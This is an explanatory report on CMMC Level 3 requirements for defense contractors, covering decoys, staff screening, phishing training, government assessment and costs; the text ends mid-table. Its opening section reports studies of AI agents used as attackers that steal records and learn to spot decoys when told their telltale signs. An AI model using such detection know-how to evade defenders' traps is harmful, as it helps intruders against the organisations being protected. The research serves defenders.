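AI agents also waste effort on decoys. In *Perry* (2025), an attacker built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet stole data in two of ten runs without decoys and in none of 30 runs with them. If decoys made no difference, both thefts would still fall in the ten decoy-free runs about 6% of the time, so that result alone is weak evidence. The agent also directed about 90% of its commands at decoys, which is stronger evidence. Much more capable models have since replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

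Whether an agent takes the bait seems to depend on where the bait is. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, first put decoys beside a page that leaked a real key. A small AI model ignored them, read the real key and exported the protected records in six requests. Ghifiardi then ran a second small model 20 times under each of three conditions:

| What the page did | Runs in which the agent stole records | Runs in which the defense cut the agent off |
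|---|---|---|
| Leaked the real key | 20 | 0 |
| Returned an error, because the leak was closed | 0 | 0 |
| Returned a planted key | 0 | 19 |

Closing the leak prevented thefts. The planted key prevented no more, but it revealed that an attacker was there and which one it was. Few experiments compare the two measures, and without that comparison a decoy can get credit for what an ordinary repair achieved. A contractor should fix the leak first and then plant the decoy where the leak was.

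Two systems described in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) fit this pattern, although their tests differed. AgentTrap placed decoys beside the vulnerable part of a website, which reduced attackers' success rate only from 95.8% to 79.2%. AgentSnare planted clues that led agents into a simulated computer, and no agent exploited the real target in 15 tasks.

The most worrying result for defenders is in *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026), where AI attackers recognised 19% of decoys without guidance and 97% when their instructions explained the telltale signs of common decoys. Both groups saw nearly the same evidence, but the instructions told the second group how to interpret it. That group mistook the real service for a decoy only 0.7% of the time.

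Cordeiro and colleagues gave their attackers a specific way to tell real from false. The warning in the Tularosa study was vague, and vague suspicion makes every machine look doubtful. That is why the results seem to contradict each other, with the Tularosa attackers doing worse when warned. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues had themselves expected that giving too much detail about the decoys would make the decoys less effective. A state group can study any decoy that is free to download, so a contractor that installs one unchanged should expect a good attacker to recognise it.

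AI also weakens the assumption that honest users never touch the bait. In another of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate AI agent that already had the correct key used the planted one instead, and the defense cut it off. If AI agents at the missile company made ten such mistakes a year instead of one, the share of alerts that were real in the earlier example would fall from 1 in 3 to 1 in 21. Ghifiardi therefore recommends mild, reversible responses, such as blocking the user for 15 minutes.

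Decoys can also help defenders learn what is attacking them. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built false services in *Say Shibboleth* that required an attacking AI agent to write some text, such as a change record, before giving it worthless secrets. They could identify which of 15 AI models was behind an attack about 90% of the time from the agent's stated identity or writing style. That could help a SOC link two intrusions, though many unrelated attackers may use the same model.

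### Costs and objections

Decoys need upkeep because an out-of-date decoy is easier to recognise and may have security flaws of its own. Cordeiro and colleagues cite an internet scan that found 7,605 decoys, 27% of which had not been updated for 31 months. A planted credential takes much less work to maintain, since it mainly needs a believable history and a working alert.

A decoy server can also put real systems at risk, because it draws an intruder onto a machine the contractor owns. Cordeiro and colleagues showed that an attacker could disable one popular decoy and falsify the information another presented. To limit this risk, NIST calls for isolating decoys from working systems, but a server that never exchanges data with other machines may look suspicious. NIST's control catalogue, quoted in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SC-26 Mappings*, adds that some uses of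 decoys may need legal advice first.

The other three methods burden the defender even when there is no intruder. Two VPN products need two sets of updates, and the 2025 draft of Revision 3 by Ross and colleagues warns that the added complexity could lead to mistakes and unauthorised configurations. Constant relocation would also make threat hunting harder, because hunters need to know what normal activity looks like.

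The hardest objection to answer is that little evidence comes from real state intrusions. Field trials tend to be small. FDD (2021), a Washington think tank, tested decoys at a small nonprofit for one week, which is far too short to show much about intruders who stay for months. Researchers also cannot randomly assign spies to networks with and without decoys. A company that catches a spy with a decoy has good reason not to disclose it, and if a spy recognises and avoids a decoy, the decoy records nothing.

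Supporters can reply that a decoy is useful even if it doesn't fool every attacker. Spies often go unnoticed for months, so even a modest chance of an early alert would be an improvement. This is a good argument for planted credentials, which cost little and rarely disturb honest staff. It is much weaker for relocation, which costs more and has no comparable experiments supporting it.

### Deception in Revision 3 and how to test it

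The 2025 draft of Revision 3 divides deception into separate requirements for concealment and misdirection (03.13.03E), decoys (03.13.08E), and tainting (03.14.16E). A simple form of tainting is to add false email addresses to an internal database, so that a message to one of them shows that somebody has copied the database.

The 2021 version labeled these methods only as cyber resiliency. The draft keeps that label but also labels diversity, randomness and concealment as penetration-resistant architecture, and decoys and relocation as damage-limiting operations. An agency that cares mainly about the two added goals now has a reason to choose these methods.

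Under the decoy requirement, a contractor must include components "specifically designed to be the target of malicious attacks". The requirement doesn't specify how many decoys are needed, where they should go or how convincing they must be, and it has no blanks for filling in those details, so one neglected decoy would satisfy its literal wording.

An assessor could ask for more. Pillitteri and Ross (2026) published the final assessment procedures together with Revision 3, and the draft version, NIST's *Assessing Enhanced Security Requirements for CUI* (2025), lets agencies and assessors tailor them. Three tests would reveal more than checking that a decoy exists:

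- **Does the alert reach anyone?** A tester uses the planted credential at night without warning the SOC, and the assessor times how long an analyst takes to act.
- **Can an intruder get out of the decoy?** The tester takes control of the decoy server and tries to reach a real one.
- **Is the decoy convincing?** Testers who know the published telltale signs sort ten real machines from ten decoys, without knowing how many there are of each. Somebody who was only guessing would get 15 or more right about 2% of the time, so a score that high suggests that a prepared intruder could tell them apart too.

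An assessor can check diversity fairly easily on paper by assuming that one product has an unknown flaw and tracing how far an intruder could get with it. For relocation and unpredictable changes, a tester could map the network on Monday and see how much of the map is still accurate on Friday. That would measure how much has changed, but an intruder using an account with the right access might find the drawings just as quickly.

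## How are people with access screened, trained and monitored?

Level 3 contractors must protect their systems when worrying information emerges about an employee (3.9.2e), and must train staff on state attackers' methods (3.2.1e and 3.2.2e). They don't have to do deeper background checks than Level 2 contractors, because the Department of Defense left the enhanced screening requirement (3.9.1e) out of Level 3.

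### How deep the background checks go

Contractors at Levels 2 and 3 must screen people before giving them access to systems that hold CUI. The Department's Level 2 guidance, reproduced in Truyo's *PS.L2-3.9.1*, lets the contractor choose the type of screening, which should match the position. Screening is meant to evaluate conduct, integrity, judgment, loyalty, reliability and stability. Checking a new engineer's criminal record and calling her last employer would tell the missile company a little about her conduct but almost nothing about her loyalty.

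Requirement 3.9.1e would have added enhanced screening, of a kind the agency specifies, and a reassessment of each person's position and access to CUI at set intervals. NIST's only example of enhanced screening is "additional background checks", which could cover credit history, court records, claimed qualifications and foreign business interests. The reassessment may be more useful than the screening, and it needn't be intrusive. For example, an engineer who moved to sales three years ago probably no longer needs the drawings, even if he is loyal.

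Screening is meant to catch people who mean harm when they apply, such as the North Koreans whom Mandiant found working undercover as IT staff. But a criminal record check is useless if the applicant is using the identity of someone with a clean record. Screening also doesn't help against an intruder who has stolen an honest engineer's account.

People cleared for classified work face much stricter requirements. The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) sets the rules for contractors that hold classified information, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) investigates their staff.

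| | Access to CUI at Level 3 | Top Secret clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Who investigates | The contractor or a firm it hires | DCSA |
| What they check | Whatever the contractor has specified | A long personal questionnaire, official records, and interviews with the applicant and people who know them |
| Who decides | The contractor | Government adjudicators, using 13 published guidelines |
| Checks after access begins | None on a schedule | Continuous vetting: automated searches of criminal, financial and other records |

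The clearance process also looks into an applicant's family life, including relatives abroad, as one old case shows. In *ISCR Case No. 02-01936*, Malone (2003) found that an American citizen born in Bangladesh had not resolved the concerns raised by his wife's Bangladeshi citizenship and his own use of a foreign passport.

Many engineers at a missile company will have clearances, so the gap matters most for colleagues who handle only CUI. The government grants clearances for access to classified information, so the company can't request one just to get a better background check.

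A contractor also can't reproduce the government's background investigation. Private employers generally can't search the FBI's criminal records, and federal law bars most of them from using lie detectors. If the company hires a screening firm, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to notify the employee in writing, get her written permission, and give her a copy of the report before acting against her because of it. Many states also limit the use of credit or criminal records. NIST's solution is for the agency to extend some or all of its own vetting to the contractor's staff through the contract, but Level 3 doesn't do this.

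### When adverse information appears

If a colleague reports that one of the missile company's engineers has been emailing drawings to his private account, requirement 3.9.2e applies, provided the company's own definition of adverse information covers such conduct.

The Department of Defense's Level 3 guide borrows a broad definition of adverse information from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, covering anything that reflects badly on a person's integrity or character. Its examples include sending sensitive information outside the company, using unapproved software, police reports, social media posts that break company policy, and the suspension of a clearance. But each contractor writes its own definition, so one might include bankruptcies and another only convictions.

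The bigger weakness of 3.9.2e is that it doesn't require anybody to look for adverse information. It applies when such information "develops or is obtained". The company's own logs may reveal a breach of policy, but the company may never learn of a conviction in another state, since nobody repeats the criminal record check. The omitted 3.9.1e would have supplied some of this information.

The guide leaves the decision to company policy. In its example, security staff learn that an employee has been convicted of shoplifting and tell human resources, which confirms the conviction with a background check. The security staff then monitor the employee's use of the systems more closely, and can remove access if the investigation finds something more serious.

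Requirement 3.9.2e sets no deadline for responding to adverse information about a person with access, and it has no blank where the Department could have specified one. NIST wants the contractor to limit the person's access or audit their actions "while the adverse information is resolved", which means before the investigation is over. But a contractor whose policy gives human resources two weeks to confirm a report could probably pass an assessment, even though an engineer named in the report could copy many drawings in that time.

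A sensible policy would cut off the most sensitive access fastest. The company could suspend the engineer's account on the design server within an hour, leave his email working, and search the logs for earlier transfers. If he was only trying to finish work at home, the company can restore his access the next day.

Quick, reversible steps, such as checking an employee's logs, also make more sense than firing because most people with adverse information on their record are not spies. Suppose one employee in 1,000 is stealing for a foreign government, and adverse information turns up on half of the thieves and a tenth of everyone else. An employee with adverse information then has about a 1 in 200 chance of being a thief.

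An assessor must confirm that the contractor has identified who has access to CUI, defined adverse information, identified the systems those people can reach, and put protective mechanisms in place. The only question the guide suggests asking is whether the contractor has defined those mechanisms. The assessor can also ask for screening records and any list of employees who pose an increased risk. A more revealing test would be to give human resources a fictitious police report on a Friday afternoon and time how long the security team takes to hear about it.

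### What the training must contain

NIST suggests that the awareness training in 3.2.1e cover dangerous emails, websites, pop-up advertisements, the use of removable devices in insecure places, and approaches to employees outside work. Approaches outside work deserve more attention than they usually get, because an email filter can't stop a stranger from befriending an engineer at a conference.

Staff repeat the training at least once a year, and it can be simple. In the guide's example, a business with eight employees buys a course from an outside company and logs who has taken it. The guide's question for assessors covers whether there is evidence that employees take part, but not whether they learned anything.

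The practical exercises in 3.2.2e, such as fake phishing emails and phone calls, must suit each person's role. An administrator might practise refusing a caller who claims to be a locked-out executive. The guide recommends running unannounced exercises throughout the year and recording who took part and what share responded correctly. The requirement itself does not set a number.

The feedback requirement sets no pass mark for training exercises. In the guide's example, 20% of the staff click on a fake phishing link. The training coordinator tells those people that they failed, tells supervisors which employees have been trained, and emails the overall results to the whole company. This meets the requirement, and would still meet it if 20% clicked again the next year.

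### Does phishing training work?

The large trials of phishing training are discouraging. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) sent ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health. They randomly assigned employees to receive either no training or one of several kinds after a click, and reported the results in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) reports a test of training at an American financial technology company. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2022) describes a 15-month experiment at a large company.

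| Trial | Employees | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | More than 19,500 | Failure rate about 1.7 percentage points lower |
| Rozema and Davis | 12,511 | No significant effect on clicking or on reporting |
| Lain and colleagues | More than 14,000 | Employees offered training after a click became more susceptible |

Ho and colleagues also found no significant link between how recently people had completed the annual awareness course and whether they failed. This comparison wasn't randomised, but it is directly relevant to 3.2.1e, which mainly requires an annual course.

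The results were weak partly because people don't read the material. In the same trial, most employees who landed on a training page left within a minute. Those who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail later, though this may be because careful people are more likely to finish a lesson. The wording of the email mattered much more than the training. Fewer than 2% of recipients fell for a request to update an Outlook password, while about 31% fell for a supposed change to the vacation policy.

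KnowBe4, which sells phishing training, reports far better results. In its 2025 figures, the share of employees who fall for a test email drops from 33% to about 4% after a year. The randomised trials are much better evidence, because KnowBe4's figures have no untrained comparison group and a customer can lower its own rate by sending easier emails.

Even a real improvement of 1.7 points wouldn't protect the missile company for long. If an intruder emails ten engineers who each have an independent 10% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is 65%. Training that cuts each engineer's chance to 8.3% lowers the combined chance only to 58%. The device certificates that Level 3 requires protect the company more, because they prevent an intruder from using a stolen password on the intruder's own computer.

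The same arithmetic helps the defender when engineers report the email. If each of the ten engineers has a 20% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 89%, and a prompt report lets the SOC delete the other nine copies. Lain and colleagues found that employees kept reporting suspicious emails throughout the 15-month study, and that pooling the reports was a practical way to detect new campaigns. So a contractor would do better to measure the time to the first report than the percentage who click. Reporting doesn't help much if the intruder writes to one carefully chosen engineer.

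None of these trials involved a state attacker or a weapons company. A spy's email may be more convincing than the test emails, so the training would probably not work any better against it.

### Privacy, fairness and foreign-born staff

Employees have reason to object to some of the ways an employer might carry out 3.9.2e. It might collect police reports, note social media posts and keep a list of people it considers risky. An employee may not know she is on the list, and the requirement gives her no right to see the information or correct it. A malicious colleague could make a false report to get her watched.

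The best reply is that a contractor can run the procedure narrowly by limiting the definition to conduct that bears on handling CUI, restricting who sees the list, and deleting entries once they are resolved. The guide's shoplifting example fits this narrower definition poorly, because a shoplifting conviction is weak evidence that someone would sell missile drawings. There is also a security argument for restraint. If staff think that admitting a mistake will put them on a list, they will stop admitting mistakes, and the SOC will learn days late that someone opened a malicious attachment.

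Foreign intelligence services put pressure on people who have family in their countries, which is why the clearance guidelines cover foreign relatives. But a private employer that screened out engineers with relatives in China could break the federal ban on discrimination by national origin, and would lose many good engineers who have done nothing wrong. It would also miss American-born employees who might be recruited because they need money.

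Export-control rules let contractors share most military technical data without a licence with "U.S. persons", a group that includes permanent residents and refugees as well as citizens, so an employer that accepts only citizens goes further than those rules require. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle Justice Department findings that it had demanded unnecessary documents from non-citizens during export-control checks. Federal law does allow employers to restrict jobs to citizens when a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it.

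### Personnel in Revision 3

The September 2025 draft of Revision 3 withdraws both personnel requirements. Ross and colleagues point to Revision 3 of SP 800-171, NIST's *Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (2024), which requires contractors to rescreen people under conditions that the agency or contractor defines, and to disable accounts when they discover significant risks associated with the user. Disabling an account is a stronger response than the extra monitoring that can satisfy 3.9.2e. Neither duty is in Revision 2 of SP 800-171, which CMMC still uses. Like the supply chain plan, the adverse-information procedure would therefore drop out of Level 3 if the Department updated only the enhanced requirements.

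The draft adds two personnel requirements, one of which is that people sign access agreements, such as nondisclosure and conflict-of-interest agreements, before they get access and again at set intervals or when the terms change. The agreements give the contractor firmer grounds for acting against somebody who breaks the rules, but they don't screen out spies, who will sign them too.

The other has the contractor verify that everyone with access meets a citizenship requirement, which is left blank for an agency to fill in. The agency could write "U.S. citizens only" or something less strict. According to myctrl.tools' *PS-3(4) Personnel Screening*, the Department's own rules for cloud systems allow U.S. persons as users, and also foreign personnel if policy permits and the responsible official approves. Administrators must be U.S. citizens, nationals or other U.S. persons.

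If the agency doesn't fill in this blank, the contractor must. That could create a legal problem for a contractor that chooses "citizens only", because it might not be able to argue that its government contract required the restriction. Agencies that adopt the requirement should therefore fill in the blank themselves.

The draft also makes feedback on exercises a separate requirement and adds training on recognising counterfeit parts and identity proofing, which means confirming that people are who they claim to be. Identity proofing would probably work better than another criminal records search against an applicant using someone else's identity.

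## How do government assessors certify a contractor at Level 3?

A contractor first needs a perfect Level 2 result from a private assessor. It then asks DIBCAC, the government's assessment team, to assess the same systems against the 24 enhanced requirements. A contractor that meets all 24 gets a certificate valid for three years. One that meets 20 to 23 may get conditional status and 180 days to fix the rest, depending on which requirements it missed. It is unclear whether DIBCAC had certified any contractor before July 2026, when the Department suspended the phase that could have brought Level 3 into contracts.

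### Applying for an assessment

If the missile company wants to bid on a contract that requires Level 3, it first hires a private assessor to check all 110 basic requirements. Under the eCFR text, the company must meet every one of them before a Level 3 assessment can start. A contractor seeking only Level 2 can pass conditionally with some lesser requirements still unmet.

A few contractors can skip the private assessor. DIBCAC was already assessing companies against SP 800-171 before the CMMC rule took effect, and a company that got a perfect score in one of those assessments holds Level 2 status for three years from the assessment date.

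The missile company then emails DIBCAC the identification number of its Level 2 assessment. DIBCAC confirms the result and contacts the company to arrange a date. The rule sets no deadline for this, so the company can't tell from the rule whether it will have a certificate in time to bid.

### Which systems the assessors look at

The company has to define the scope before the assessment. The Level 3 scope can be all or part of the Level 2 scope, so the company could have only its design network assessed.

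Some equipment gets much closer attention at Level 3 than it did at Level 2:

| Equipment | Level 2 assessment | Level 3 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Design server that holds the drawings | All 110 basic requirements | All 24 enhanced requirements, and a limited check of the 110 |
| Firewalls, log servers and other security equipment | The basic requirements relevant to what it does | The relevant enhanced requirements, and a limited check of the 110 |
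| Computers that could hold drawings but aren't meant to | A review of the security plan, with a limited check if it raises questions | The same as the design server |
| Milling machines, test equipment and government-supplied equipment | A review of the security plan only | The same as the design server, but another device may supply a missing safeguard |
| Laptop that only displays a virtual desktop | Out of scope | Out of scope |

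DIBCAC can check any of the 110 basic requirements on anything in scope. If it finds one unmet, it may pause the Level 3 assessment while the company fixes the problem, put it on hold, or end it immediately. The rule doesn't specify which failures justify which response. DIBCAC is likely to find unmet requirements on milling machines, because the private assessor only read about them.

The last row of the table applies to the earlier example of an intruder who takes screenshots of an engineer's virtual desktop. The laptop is out of scope if the company has set up the virtual desktop to exchange only keystrokes, mouse movements and the screen image with it. The company must be ready to justify leaving the laptop out. Assessors don't check what software it runs, but they still check that only approved equipment can connect to the design network.

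### How a requirement becomes a set of statements

DIBCAC uses the procedures in *Assessing Enhanced Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross, Pillitteri and Dempsey, 2022), written for the 2021 edition of SP 800-172. NIST replaced these procedures in May 2026, but the CMMC rule still uses them.

Requirement 3.1.3e, which controls what crosses the boundary between the office network and the design network, becomes three statements:

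- Secure information transfer solutions are defined.
- The information flows between security domains on connected systems are identified.
- The defined solutions are employed to control those flows.

The first statement gives an assessor little to check, because the Department didn't name any solutions when it filled in the blank. The other two need evidence from the company, which the assessor can gather by three methods:

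| Method | What it involves | At the missile company |
|---|---|---|
| Examine | Reading, inspecting or observing documents, equipment and activities | Compare the list of permitted transfers with the boundary device's settings and logs |
| Interview | Talking to the people responsible | Ask a network administrator how drawings get to the factory |
| Test | Operating a safeguard under set conditions and comparing the result with what should happen | Try to send a dummy drawing, tagged as CUI, to an outside address |

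Suppose the boundary device blocks the dummy drawing, but the administrator mentions a nightly backup from the design server to an office server that isn't on the list. The company hasn't identified all its information flows, so the second statement is false. All the statements have to be true, so the company fails the whole requirement even though the device worked.

A test can also answer a question that documents leave open. Under 3.5.1e, the company's laptops and its VPN gateway must authenticate each other. The gateway's settings may show that it requires a certificate from every laptop, but not that the laptops check the gateway. An assessor could set up a fake gateway and see whether a company laptop connects to it. If it does, the company fails the requirement.

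DIBCAC doesn't have to run that test. Ross and colleagues don't expect an assessor to use every method they list, and they leave open how deeply to examine each item and how many items to cover. An assessor can follow the procedure either by reading the gateway's settings or by attacking it with a false gateway, but will learn much more from the attack.

### What counts as met

The rule requires evidence in final form, so a draft policy does not count, even if the staff already follow it. An assessor who finds a statement unmet must document why the evidence falls short.

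During the assessment and for ten business days afterwards, DIBCAC may reassess a requirement it has judged unmet if the company has more evidence, the evidence doesn't materially affect other results, and DIBCAC hasn't yet delivered its report. This would help a company that had mislaid the signed report of its last penetration test, but rarely one that hadn't done a test.

Under the rule, an assessor must record a requirement as met despite either of two kinds of real gap, if the company has documented the gap properly.

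An **enduring exception** is equipment that the company can't feasibly bring into full compliance. The missile company might have a test bench that has to match the old software on a missile already in service. If the security plan describes the bench and any measures that reduce the risk, assessors don't deduct points for the gap.

A **temporary deficiency** is a problem that arose after the company met the requirement and that has a known fix. The rule gives the example of encryption software. The government validates particular versions, and a patch can turn a validated version into one that it hasn't validated. Without some allowance, a contractor would have to choose between fixing a security flaw and passing its assessment. The rule sets no standard limit on how long a temporary deficiency may last, so an assessor has to judge whether the company is making progress on the fix or just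 putting it off.

A perfect score of 24 can therefore include equipment that doesn't meet every requirement.

### A contractor that meets 20 of the 24

At Level 2, a contractor loses one, three or five points for failing a requirement, depending on how much damage the gap could do. At Level 3, each of the 24 requirements is worth one point. Conditional status requires at least 80% of the points, which means a contractor needs at least 20.

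The contractor also has to meet seven particular requirements at once, because the rule doesn't allow them in a plan of action:

- the security operations center (3.6.1e)
- the incident response team (3.6.2e)
- the use of threat intelligence in risk assessment (3.11.1e)
- the written reasons for its choice of security solutions (3.11.4e)
- the assessment and monitoring of supply chain risks (3.11.6e)
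- the supply chain risk plan (3.11.7e)
- the protection or separation of specialised equipment (3.14.3e)

So the missile company's result depends on which four requirements it misses:

| Score | What the company is missing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Control of information flows, automatic detection of misconfigured components, threat hunting, penetration testing | Conditional status |
| 20 | The same, except that it has done its penetration test but has no 24-hour SOC | No status |
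| 23 | Written reasons for its security choices | No status |
| 19 | Any five requirements | No status |

A company can miss exactly four of the 24 requirements in 10,626 ways, and only 2,380 of those (22%) avoid all seven requirements on the list. Real failures aren't random, but a company that expects to score 20 should check the list before considering its total score.

The seven requirements that a contractor can't defer aren't necessarily the strongest safeguards. A contractor can defer isolation, mutual authentication, threat hunting and penetration testing all at once and still win a Level 3 contract, but it can't defer explaining why it chose its security products. The section of the rule that lists the seven gives no reason for the choice. The Department may have put the risk assessment and its documentation first because a contractor needs to understand its risks before it can choose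 sensible safeguards. It may also have judged that six months is too short to build a security operations center (SOC), but that wouldn't explain why a contractor can't defer the written explanation of its product choices, which might take a few days. NIST withdrew four of the seven requirements in its 2025 draft of Revision 3.

With conditional status, the company can win the contract while it works through its plan of action. If it gets the status on 1 March, it must fix all four problems by 28 August, 180 days later. DIBCAC must also return, check those four requirements and post the results by that date. A company that finishes its work in the last week of August may miss the deadline because no assessor is free.

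If the company misses the deadline, its status expires. The Department can then use the usual contract remedies, and the company can't win another Level 3 contract for that system until it earns a new status. If the company meets the deadline, its three years still run from 1 March, so using the full 180 days leaves about two and a half years of final status.

### Appeals, the certificate and yearly affirmation

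If the missile company thinks an assessor made a mistake, it has 21 days to submit a written appeal identifying the disputed requirements. The appeal goes to a quality assurance team within DIBCAC. The appeal provision does not mention an outside reviewer, whereas at Level 2 a company that disagrees with a private assessment firm can eventually take the dispute to The Cyber AB, the private body that authorises such firms.

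The company must also keep its evidence for six years. It stores the files itself, but calculates a hash of each one and gives DIBCAC the list. If somebody later questions the certificate, investigators can use the hashes to tell whether the company has altered a file since the assessment. The hashes don't show whether the original file was accurate.

After that, the company relies largely on its own checks. Each year a senior representative responsible for compliance, called the affirming official, has to state that the company has implemented all the requirements and will continue to meet them. The official affirms Level 2 and Level 3 separately because different assessors check them. After three years, the company needs new Level 2 and Level 3 assessments.

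The Department office that runs CMMC can have DIBCAC reassess a company sooner if a private assessor, an employee or anyone else familiar with the company's security reports a problem. The new result overrides the old one, and a company that fails is ineligible for new Level 3 contracts until it earns another status. An administrator who knows that the affirming official signed a false statement can therefore report it, which may lead to a new assessment.

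### DIBCAC and its other work

DIBCAC is part of the Defense Contract Management Agency, which oversees contractors for the Department. Besides conducting Level 3 assessments, DIBCAC assesses The Cyber AB and every private firm that wants to become a Level 2 assessor, because those firms will hold sensitive information about the companies they assess.

Federal News Network reported in May 2026 that DIBCAC had also been assessing selected contractors directly against SP 800-171 for more than six years. In the most thorough type, a High assessment, government staff review the contractor's self-assessment and documents, then have the contractor demonstrate that it has done what its security plan describes. This is good preparation for Level 3, but it gave the assessors no practice in judging a threat hunt or a supply chain plan.

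DIBCAC's director, Nick DelRosso, told the outlet that contractors struggle most with multifactor authentication and with encryption that meets the Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS). Encryption is hard to fix quickly because it depends on what a company's suppliers sell. The company has to replace any product that doesn't support the standard. It has to switch the others to a special mode and test them, because the change can break other things.

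Multifactor authentication and validated encryption are basic requirements, so falling short on either can stop a contractor before it reaches Level 3. A company that uses multifactor authentication only for remote and privileged users loses three points at Level 2 and can't defer extending it to everyone else. A company whose encryption works but lacks government validation also loses three points. An exception in the rule lets it defer the fix and hold conditional Level 2 status, but it can't start a Level 3 assessment until the fix is complete.

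DelRosso also said that when his assessors encounter an unfamiliar product, they work out what the requirement and its statements call for, then ask the contractor to explain or demonstrate how the product meets them. This is sensible, since no assessor can know every product, but the result then depends partly on whether the assessor notices when an explanation is incomplete. DelRosso wants contractors to get the same assessment from any team.

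### Has anyone earned a Level 3 certificate?

In May 2026, DIBCAC had received some requests for Level 3 assessments and had "a few scheduled in the near term", according to DelRosso. He expected demand to rise quickly over the following year. Many of the companies that were preparing suspected, but did not know, that they would need Level 3, and wanted to avoid a rush when a contract depended on it.

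He described the scheduled assessments as a chance to try out procedures before the rush. That suggests DIBCAC had completed few Level 3 assessments by then, and perhaps none. The Department suspended the next phase about two months later, and it isn't clear whether the scheduled assessments went ahead.

No contractor is confirmed to hold a Level 3 certificate. Some may hold one, because DIBCAC enters its results in government databases and contractors don't have to announce them. Without a known case, most of the procedure described here is still a design. Nobody outside the government can say how many contractors pass on the first attempt, how often assessors choose a test over a document review, or how long an assessment takes.

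### Are there enough assessors?

In *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the program's capacity and raised a concern about the number of private assessors. By December 2025, The Cyber AB had authorised 92 firms, and 633 people had qualified as certified assessors. The Department hadn't assessed or documented what it would do if these proved too few.

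Department officials told GAO that private assessment capacity was outside their control, and that they could waive assessments if necessary. GAO replied that waivers wouldn't remove the shortage, and that too many would defeat the purpose of checking contractors. Department policy also treats waivers as inappropriate when a contract needs companies cleared for classified work. Such companies are likely candidates for Level 3, so waivers would be least useful for contracts involving the most sensitive information. The Department accepted GAO's recommendation to identify and plan for such outside risks.

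Tens of thousands of contractors may need assessing, according to Federal News Network. If 30,000 of them needed a private assessment every three years, that would be 10,000 a year, or about two a week for each of the 92 firms. If each assessment took three certified assessors, each of the 633 assessors would have to work on about 47 a year.

Experts quoted in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) think the program needs thousands of third-party assessors instead of about 100. The 100 matches the number of firms, but thousands of firms looks like too many, since on the numbers above even 2,000 would each do only five assessments a year. Thousands of individual assessors is much more plausible.

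GAO's warning doesn't cover DIBCAC's own staffing. DelRosso said his team had trained for Level 3 and had "the capability to execute", but he also hoped demand would grow gradually. The published interview gives no staff numbers. A small team might be enough, since far fewer contractors need Level 3 than Level 2.

The two shortages are connected. Every Level 3 contractor needs a private assessment first, so it waits in the same queue as everybody else. A new private firm can't start work until DIBCAC has assessed it. In December 2025, 14 firms were waiting for that assessment. Another 14 had passed and were waiting for The Cyber AB, and 92 were already authorised, so DIBCAC had passed at least 106 firms. If the Department adds hundreds more firms to shorten the Level 2 queue, assessing them will take up the time of the only people who can certify a contractor at Level 3.

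## How many contractors need Level 3, what does it cost, and why was it suspended?

In 2023, the Defense Department estimated that 1,487 contractors would need Level 3. Its 2025 estimate was 3,380. Both are 1% or less of the companies under CMMC. By the Department's figures, a small contractor would spend about $4.3 million in its first three years and a larger one about $34 million. The Department suspended Level 3 in July 2026, together with private Level 2 assessments, for reasons that included cost and a shortage of assessors. As of 5 December 2026, it doesn't appear to have set a date to resume Level 3.

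### Two official counts

The lower count comes from the CMMC rule that the Department of Defense proposed in December 2023. The higher count comes from the department's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2025), the rule that put CMMC into contracts.

| | 2023 estimate | 2025 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Small contractors at Level 3 | 1,327 | 2,298 |
| Larger contractors at Level 3 | 160 | 1,082 |
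| Total at Level 3 | 1,487 | 3,380 |
| All contractors under CMMC | 221,286 | 337,968 |
| Level 3 share | 0.7% | 1% |

To get the 2025 total, the Department started from 28,164 companies that win its contracts, excluding very small purchases and companies that sell only off-the-shelf goods. It assumed two bidders for every winner and five subcontractors for every bidder, which multiplies the number by 12. The Department doesn't track losing bidders or subcontractors, so its experts guessed both ratios. The method also treats every bidder and subcontractor as a different company. If the missile company bids on one contract and is a subcontractor on three others, the method may count it four times.

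The Department then assigned 1% of the total to Level 3, using whole percentages for every level. The 2023 share of 0.67% would have given about 2,270 contractors, so rounding may explain more than half of the increase.

The number of larger contractors grew most, from 160 to 1,082. In 2025 the Department applied the same split, 68% small and 32% larger, to every level, but in 2023 it had expected only 11% of Level 3 contractors to be larger. The 2023 count looks better suited to Level 3, although it is older. The Department apparently still relied on it for the final CMMC rule in 2024, because the worked examples published with that rule use the same second-year numbers, 45 new small contractors and five larger ones.

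### How a program office chooses Level 3

The program office chooses the CMMC level, and the contracting officer only writes it into the contract. In its notice of the 2024 rule, the Department lists three things to consider: how critical the program is, how sensitive the information is, and how severe the cyber threat is.

A program office could reasonably require Level 2 for the fin of an old missile that many countries already own, and Level 3 for the seeker of a new missile.

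In the 2023 proposal, the Department planned to choose levels during the phase-in based partly on market research and how likely it was that enough capable companies would compete. This makes sense for a buyer but can weaken security. Few companies can make an advanced seeker, for example, so the program office with the most to protect may also have the strongest reason to require a lower level.

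The prime contractor or the next company up the chain chooses the level for a subcontract, based on the information the subcontractor will handle. If a prime contractor sends a machine shop only the dimensions of one part instead of the whole design, the shop may not need Level 3.

### What one contractor would pay

The Department counts engineering costs at Level 3 but not at Level 2. These costs cover hardware, software, yearly fees and the labour to install and renew the equipment. Contractors have had to meet the 110 basic requirements since the end of 2017, so the Department reasoned that they should already have paid to meet them. The enhanced requirements were new, so the Department counted their full cost.

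That is a fair way to measure what the rule adds, but it understates what some contractors would pay. The Department's inspector general found in 2019 that contractors did not consistently implement the basic requirements. A company that is still behind would have to pay to catch up before paying the costs in this table.

| Cost over three years | Small contractor | Larger contractor |
|---|---|---|
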